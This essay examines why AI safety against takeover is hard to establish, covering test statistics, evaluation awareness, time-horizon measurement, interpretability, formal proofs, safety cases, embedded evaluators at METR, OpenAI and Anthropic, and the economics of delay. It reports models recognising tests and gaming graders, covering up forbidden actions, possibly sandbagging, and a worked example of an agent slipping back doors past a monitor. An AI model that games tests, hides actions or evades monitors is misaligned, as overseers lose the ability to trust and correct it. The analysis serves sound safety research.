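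Driverless cars are easier to test for safety than AI systems are for the risk of takeover. A company can measure its cars' death rate in ordinary service, because a crash kills a few people and the company can then stop and investigate, but nobody can estimate the rate of AI takeovers by counting them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that even driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people than American drivers do, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate needs nearly a hundred deaths to be that precise.

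Engineers often avoid this arithmetic by analysing a machine's parts. But in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that traditional hazard analysis works best when accidents can be traced to a broken component and the system behaves predictably and doesn't learn new abilities. AI systems often don't meet these conditions, and they can be dangerous even when every part works as its makers intended. Barrett and colleagues recommend a newer method that models people and machines together as a control structure. They don't claim that it addresses alignment, and they leave open whether it would work for a superintelligence.

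Developers can also improve on random testing by deliberately searching for failures, and they find many. But they can't calculate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing, because the result depends on how good the searchers were. Attackers may search longer and more cleverly once the model is public.

A more radical approach would calculate the failure rate without observing any failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes work towards this at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies alignment mathematically. ARC hopes to use a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic. Similarly, a person could calculate the odds of a loaded die from the position of the lead, without rolling it. Developers could then train the network to lower the estimated rate.

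Under this method, an analyst may not assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, even for one part of a network. Winer also warns against checking the parts one by one. No single neuron can be deceptive, so an analyst who examined each in isolation would find no deception, even if the network as a whole were deceptive.

One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network on random noise more efficiently than sampling does. However, its accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights, whereas a trained model has learned a lot of structure and receives inputs from real people. Winer says ARC still needs tools to handle that structure and those inputs, as well as a precise definition of good behaviour.

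### When a model can recognise the test

The rule of three also assumes that tests resemble real use. In Vaid's experiments, one extra sentence in the instructions made cheating far more common, so a developer who had tested only the original wording would have badly underestimated the problem. Real use differs from tests in many ways, and people often don't know in advance which differences matter.

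How reassuring a pass is depends on how many dangerous models would also pass. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, so each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing. Suppose also that 95% of the 800 safe models pass, or 760. If half of the dangerous models pass too, 100 of the 860 models that pass are dangerous, or 11.6%. If 90% of the dangerous models pass, the figure is 180 out of 940, or 19.1%, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the test.

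| Share of dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model is dangerous after it passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 19.1% |
| 95% | 20.0% |
| 99% | 20.7% |

In the last row, passing slightly raises the probability that a model is dangerous, because dangerous models pass more often than safe ones. This could happen if a dangerous model answered the test more carefully than a safe model, which has no need to. As the pass rate of dangerous models rises, a failure stays informative for much longer than a pass does. When 90% of dangerous models pass, a failure still raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 33%.

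Repeating the test helps only if dangerous models sometimes fail it. If each dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each time, independently, then only about 1% of the models that pass five tests in a row are dangerous. If half of the dangerous models instead recognise every test and always pass, about 14% of the models that pass all five are dangerous. More tests of the same kind will never remove the 100 models that always pass.

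In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars met the legal limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn during training to behave differently when tested, without its developers intending it or knowing about it.

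Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has reported the same tendency in its newer models and warned that they may respond by giving the answers evaluators expect.

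A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. If it were just as suspicious during ordinary work, it might behave well there too. The danger is a model that can tell tests from ordinary work and has a reason to treat them differently. The unfinished versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied had something like such a reason, since they kept or broke promises depending on what they believed the grader wanted.

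More realistic tests should help, because a fake website or an inconsistent file can reveal that a situation is a test. But a more capable model can detect subtler clues. Tests also cannot be realistic in the most important respect, because a developer cannot give a model a real opportunity to get away with seizing power and see whether the model takes it.

### When a model outgrows the test

Some models are safe because they are too weak to do much harm, whatever their goals. A developer who relies on this needs to establish an upper limit on what the model can do, and that is becoming harder.

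The best-known measure of general progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

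A test cannot show which models are more capable if they all pass every task, and METR's earlier tasks were nearing that point. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, discussed its estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had nearly exhausted the tasks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. It also extends much further above the estimate than below it, so a safety argument that relies on the model being weak has to hold even at the upper end.

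Results like these also become sensitive to analytical choices that used to make little difference. When METR (2026) corrected an error in its statistical model, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore good evidence of how fast AI is improving but weaker evidence of exactly what a particular model can do.

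The unit is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR has written harder tasks and can write more, but they take a lot of specialist time. Even two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. If horizons keep doubling every few months, the new tasks will not stay hard for long.

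Work that depends on judgement is harder still to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This matters for safety because planning a takeover, or choosing which research would speed up AI, may be more like these tasks than like programming exercises.

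A 50% horizon can also understate the danger, because a system attempting something harmful may need to succeed only once, whereas an employer wants one that nearly always succeeds. With a 10% chance per attempt and no penalty for failure, 20 independent attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success. Every estimate assumes that the model is trying its best, but a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform.

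### Looking inside

Researchers could avoid many of these problems if they could read a model's goals directly. They can see every number in the network, but it is hard to work out what billions of numbers mean together. Interpretability research aims to do this.

Anthropic's interpretability team long sought a complete account of how networks produce behaviour, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how those components interact. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, partly because a complete account had proved difficult to achieve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) also described needs too urgent to wait for that. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had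 been "thinking" at the time.

Newer models were also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so anyone who read only its written reasoning could miss more. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text worked well enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring, but Lindsey did not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

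Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers could measure their progress. Two leading teams have now put aside the approach that came closest to offering a full inspection. Neither change proves that a complete explanation is impossible, and partial tools may do more good in the next few years. But when a partial tool or a behavioural test finds no deception, that is weak evidence that there is none unless researchers know how often the method detects deception when it is present.

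Interpretability tools can also find things that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests. For example, if 50,000 spots each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 50 will seem to respond by luck.

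Several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. They also warn that the available data may fit more than one explanation equally well. An inspector who found an explanation that made a model's behaviour look harmless would still have to rule out the other explanations that fit the data.

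### What mathematics forbids and what it allows

Neither testing nor inspection gives certainty, which is a reason to ask for a proof. Some researchers have argued that a proof of safety is impossible in principle. Their argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

He argued by contradiction. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that reads another program's text, uses the checker to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and then runs forever if the answer is yes or stops if the answer is no. When this new program is given its own text, the checker's answer about it is wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist.

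Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). If an instruction to do something terrible is added to the end of any harmless program, the combined program causes harm only if the original part stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs would therefore also be a perfect detector of programs that stop. The paper concluded that no algorithm can contain every possible superintelligence while letting it do anything useful. It also argues from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can reliably determine whether a machine is superintelligent.

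The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every possible program. A developer needs an answer about only one program and can choose one that is easy to check. For example, it is easy to see that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. A checker can also leave some programs undecided. If it approves only programs that come with a valid proof of safety, it will never approve a harmful one, provided that the definition of harm is right. It will also reject some safe programs, which a cautious developer can accept.

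Turing's argument also depends on programs that can run for an unlimited time. A typical neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of output, so in principle a checker could settle many questions about that step by brute force, but in practice this would take an enormous amount of computation. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of networks built from a common type of artificial neuron is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They did verify some properties of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but each network had only 300 of these neurons. For today's large models, the size of the calculation is a more serious obstacle than undecidability.

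*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a way to use proofs without analysing every possible program. The framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how doses change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would set a level below which it must not fall. The verifier would have to prove that the chosen doses do not take blood sugar below that level.

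An untrusted AI could help write the proof, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Nobody would need to understand the AI's motives if a simple, reliable program checked each step of the proof. The framework also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, where certainty cannot be achieved.

The main objection is that the proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. Blood sugar is already hard to model accurately. For an AI that advises millions of people, the proof would require a mathematical description of how people respond to advice and a definition of harm without loopholes. Goodhart's law applies too, since a powerful system searching for plans that meet an imperfect specification may find one that fits the wording but still does damage.

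Experience with ordinary software suggests that proofs can prevent errors, but only in the parts of a program they cover. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed random code to compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run, and found errors in every compiler they tested. One of these was CompCert, much of which had been proved correct by its makers, and the errors found in it lay outside the proved part.

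The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on guaranteed safety, with Dalrymple as its director. By January 2026 he had become more optimistic, partly because trusted models might be used for monitoring, though this would not give the kind of guarantee he had proposed in 2024. This does not show that he has abandoned proofs, and the two methods can work together.

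Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that large language models are making it feasible to formally verify software, or prove that it is correct, at a much larger scale. This could strengthen the software that surrounds an AI system, such as the program that keeps it off the internet. A proof that this program has no flaws would hold whatever the AI's goals were and however well it recognised tests. But a capable AI might still persuade someone with permission to switch the program off to do so.

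## What would justify confidence in a system, and how much is enough

No single test, inspection or proof can establish that a capable AI system is safe, but a developer can combine several of them. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the car industry, hospitals and high-rise builders have since adopted them.

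### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, which should be narrow enough that someone could prove it wrong. "This model, working only for our own engineers, will not sabotage our security software in the next six months" is much better than "The model is safe," which is too vague. The evidence might include test results, design records and logs of past use. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim. A reviewer who did not write the case then looks for flaws in it.

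In a safety case, developers most easily neglect the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published template for AI safety cases that went straight from evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack. If a model fails in all 100 attempts to devise such an attack, the developer still has to explain why those attempts were a rigorous enough test, why it believes the model was trying, and why a skilled user couldn't supply whatever the model lacked.

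A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He found that they had treated the safety case as paperwork, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

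Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a similar worry about AI. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue for a conclusion tends to stop looking for reasons against it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks, from the first design decisions until the system is retired. They compare AI with aircraft, which are safe because of thousands of engineering decisions, not only because of successful test flights. They complain that most of the AI literature covers only whether a finished model is fit for release.

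### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues, including Krueger, sorted the arguments that a developer could make into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might be able to, but the safeguards around it would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards, but it will not try.
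- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

Inability is the easiest of these arguments to make for a weak model and the first to fail as models improve. It becomes hard to demonstrate while it is still true, because developers run out of tests that the models fail. Control arguments also weaken, because more capable models are better at finding gaps in their supervision. Developers can improve the safeguards, so a control argument may hold for several generations of models, but they have to make the argument again for each one.

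Greater capability makes a model's good behaviour in tests less reliable evidence that it is trustworthy, though it doesn't make the model less trustworthy. A model that recognises a test can behave well in it for reasons unrelated to its goals.

Deference is the only argument that needs highly capable AI, and someone must first show that the AI advisers are trustworthy. Developers might use each generation of AI to assess the next, but mistakes would then accumulate. If ten successive assessments each have an independent 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 82%.

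The same paper suggested that reviewers should also see a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers devised risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Their point about the history is fair, but it does not show that reviewers would learn nothing from reading a risk case alongside a safety case. The Nimrod's reviewers would have benefited from someone assigned to argue that the aircraft would catch fire.

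### A small example

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a coding agent on its own software for six months. It worries that the agent might plant a back door, a hidden way into the company's systems. A control argument might go as follows.

1. **Claim.** The chance that the agent plants a working back door during the six months is below 1 in 1,000.
2. **Argument.** A working back door takes three separate changes to the code. A second AI model, the monitor, reads every change, and staff shut the agent down for good at the first true alarm. The agent therefore gets one attempt, in which it must slip all three changes past the monitor.
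3. **Evidence.** Testers told a copy of the agent to hide harmful changes in ordinary work. The monitor caught 95% of them.
4. **Calculation.** The chance of missing all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

The third step is the weakest because it assumes that the copy hid its changes as skilfully as the agent would if it had its own reasons to. The copy may have held back, or the testers may have asked for the wrong tricks. If the monitor would catch only half of the agent's best efforts, the chance of a back door rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 8, which is a thousand times higher. Running the same test ten thousand more times would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether that figure applies to the agent's best efforts.

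A good reviewer would therefore spend little time on the arithmetic and a lot on devising new attacks. The reviewer would also ask whether the monitor's misses are independent. If 5% of disguises fool the monitor every time, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it will miss every attempt by an attacker who keeps using one randomly chosen disguise.

Outsiders have begun to challenge real safeguards in this way. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected live systems, though METR had not verified this.

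### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases of the kind that nuclear engineers write "an aspirational north star". The company said that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity. It nevertheless thought that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it issued early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

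The word "training" matters here because it partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had described a formal risk assessment for models the company released to outsiders. It covered internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model would get around human oversight.

By November, after a pause in its most advanced training, OpenAI had divided a model's development and use into three stages, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards at each stage. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, with no live internet access. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before employees can use it, then monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse and against misalignment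 on a large scale.

OpenAI also says that it can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This control measure is fairly easy to test by giving the order and timing the result. But it does little good unless somebody notices that something is wrong, so a safety case would also need evidence of how quickly somebody would notice.

Anthropic has published risk reports, which come closer to a written safety case, and has had METR review parts of them. In the first, a pilot from the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provided the outside challenge.

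One risk the February 2026 report covered was that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research and development. Anthropic used an inability argument. It argued that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. Its evidence included a survey of its staff on how they used the model.

METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The survey had too small a sample and too few answer options, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Most seriously, the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could take over the work completely.

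METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic was like the mayor who judges a bridge by its appearance and happens to be right, except that Anthropic had more evidence than it published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a non-public supplement that included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research.

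Six months later, the inability argument was already weaker. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public also got a slightly different picture than METR did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. In private, it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement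 is consistent with that figure, but "about 2" would have told readers more.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The speed of AI research matters for justified confidence because safety cases go out of date. If the next model arrives in half the time, reviewers have half as long to find the mistakes in the current case. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure that speed from inside the company.

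They worked from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to make a model), headcount and use of AI. Brinsa adds that they saw scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees first got access to them. They did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's AI for free, mostly for data analysis.

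Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks with clearly gradable results. A speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), quote METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years from October 2023.

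The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

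METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. On a simple reading, a rate that has doubled from 1 to 2 would have reached only 1.2 without AI's help. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life".

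Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR regarded this as very loose evidence, but the two figures are compatible. If AI speeds up 55% of the work of developing a model by a factor of 12 and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.496).

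### Whose confidence counts

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to give its highest-level conclusions, and to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

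Three groups had different grounds for the same belief. Anthropic's researchers had the data and knew how it was produced, though even they disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR had much of the data and had been familiar with it for a few months. Everyone else had METR's word and the benchmark analysis, which on its own is consistent with almost no acceleration.

Relying on someone's word can be reasonable, as when most patients believe their doctors without reading the scans. But a patient can take the scans to a second doctor, and nobody outside Anthropic can get a second opinion on the redacted evidence. METR acknowledged this, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

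Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, and the second raises a real safety problem, since publishing methods for faster AI research would make global coordination harder. But that concern does not rule out showing the evidence to a second evaluator or a government in confidence. The public still could not check the conclusion, but it would at least be relying on more than one reviewer.

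Some details of the process also affect how far METR's judgment can be trusted. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed this, and also said that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody pays it for the work.

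The same applies to a government or a rival developer deciding whether to trust Anthropic. A developer may have excellent grounds for thinking its system is safe but be unable to give those grounds to anyone who doesn't already trust it.

### Evaluators on the premises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading developers embed outside evaluators in their companies, and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, they had company equipment and could use internal tools, but Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the access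 as equivalent to an employee's.

One weakness of ordinary reviews is that the developer chooses what the reviewer reads. An embedded reviewer with an employee's access can come across a worrying document that nobody thought to send. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also help with redactions, since a second team could run them and see whether it got the same answer.

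OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as pilot assessors of OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols include dispute procedures, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. Using four organisations gives OpenAI some protection against one evaluator's blind spots. But few people are qualified for such work, and METR now works inside both companies, so a mistaken assumption at METR could affect the conclusions about both.

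These arrangements are all voluntary. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments build up third-party reviewers, encourage companies to share safety cases, and consider using the cases to check compliance with future regulation. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back. It would also need a rule on redactions that the developer could not set alone.

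### How safe is safe enough

A reviewer with full access still needs a standard for judging a system. Krueger wants developers to show with very high confidence that their systems are safe. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says a company that risks killing everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the system met clear standards. He notes that this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

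But he also warns against very high absolute standards, such as a formal proof of safety or a near-universal consensus. While the world waits for those, people will keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might strike. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He uses an annual risk of 0.1% for existential catastrophes from causes other than AI, or roughly 10% over a century.

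A simple model shows how these figures bear on the decision to wait. Let r be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if somebody builds it now, and d the amount by which another year of safety work would reduce that chance. Let b be the chance of dying from something else during the year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would put an end to those other deaths. A person's chance of coming through is then 1 − r without the delay and (1 − b) × (1 − r + d) with it. Waiting is better when

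d > b × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − b)

The same formula works for civilisation as a whole if b is the yearly risk of another existential catastrophe.

| Risk from AI if built now | Yearly fall that justifies waiting, for individuals (b = 0.75%) | Yearly fall that justifies waiting, for civilisation (b = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 0.10 points |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 0.08 points |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.05 points |
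| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.01 points |

Carlsmith concludes that AI risk has to fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades. But if the risk starts at 1%, individuals would need safety work to remove three quarters of it in a single year. He therefore criticises people who would hold out for a pause even at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast the risk was falling.

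Bostrom considered only the interests of people alive today and concluded in 2026 that less delay is justified. As Carlsmith reports the argument, even a perfectly run slowdown should usually be short, perhaps a few years at most once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. Bostrom's model counts better lives as well as longer ones, so each year of delay loses more than in the formula above. The conclusion holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because it depends mainly on how fast the risk falls. On this view, a high risk that safety work can't reduce is no reason to wait, since people would die of other causes in the meantime.

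Carlsmith replies that leaving out future people is "a morally glaring omission". Including them moves the decision towards the right-hand column of the table. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains. By the formula, individuals should wait ten years and then go ahead with a 7% chance of death, while civilisation should wait 29 years, until the risk is 0.9%. If safety work instead halves the risk every year, individuals should wait four years, until the risk is 1.25%, and civilisation should wait seven, until it is 0.16%.

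So faster progress on safety shortens the best delay and leaves less danger when it ends. People's interests in waiting also conflict, which the average for individuals doesn't show. If the risk from AI is 20%, a healthy young person with a 0.1% chance of dying this year gains from waiting a year if the risk falls by about 0.08 percentage points, while somebody very old or ill, with a 10% chance of dying, needs it to fall by nearly 9.

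The model is crude, as Carlsmith says of all models of this kind. Delay might add less risk than the model assumes, because a safe superintelligence might not end the other dangers, at least in its first years, and weaker AI tools might reduce them during the delay. But AI might also make biological weapons easier to build. If that raised the background risk to civilisation from 0.1% to 1% a year, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay, from a starting risk of 20%, would rise from 0.08 to 0.81 percentage points.

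British safety regulation already combines two of Carlsmith's positions that may seem to clash, his demand for nuclear-grade safety cases and his warning about absolute standards. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 to a member of the public as intolerable in nearly all circumstances. Below that ceiling, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A detailed safety case lets a reviewer see how large the risk is and how much another year of work would reduce it.

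The AI version would need a different ceiling, since a 7% chance of killing everyone is far above 1 in 10,000. It would also need an estimate of d, and no one has a good one. One relevant figure is how a developer splits its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR planned to check that split at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

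## Why developers are pushed to deploy too early

Carlsmith compares risk and delay to work out how long the world should wait, but in practice a developer decides. The developer keeps much of the profit if a release goes well, while everyone bears the loss if it ends in catastrophe. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality, and their usual example is a factory whose smoke makes its neighbours ill.

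### Private profit and shared risk

In the December 2023 talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) imagined a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Krueger wanted to say he would refuse, but he thought that if systems like that exist, "we're probably all going to die very quickly".

US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of dying costs each person about $10. A selfish developer might accept that $10 cost to gain $1 billion, even though the risk costs all 8 billion people together about $80 billion, not counting future generations.

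Krueger's "very quickly" is too strong if each release carries a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, since it would take about 690,000 releases to bring the chance of extinction to 50%. But the developer's incentive to release is almost as strong at much higher risks. At one in a thousand, the developer's own share of the cost is $10,000, still trivial compared with a billion dollars, and it would take only about 690 releases to reach 50%.

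Most developers presumably care about other people, and some would turn the money down, but a developer who refuses leaves the billion dollars for someone with fewer scruples. The usual remedies for an externality also work badly here. Governments can make a polluter compensate its victims, but nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and even in a smaller catastrophe a company can't lose more than it owns.

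Krueger also argued that progress on alignment can increase the temptation to deploy too early. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what they ask. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work, although its developer still doesn't know how it does that work or whether to trust it. Krueger calls this stage the "ditch of danger". For example, customers will soon give their passwords to a coding agent that follows 99% of its instructions, though they wouldn't use one that ignores half of them.

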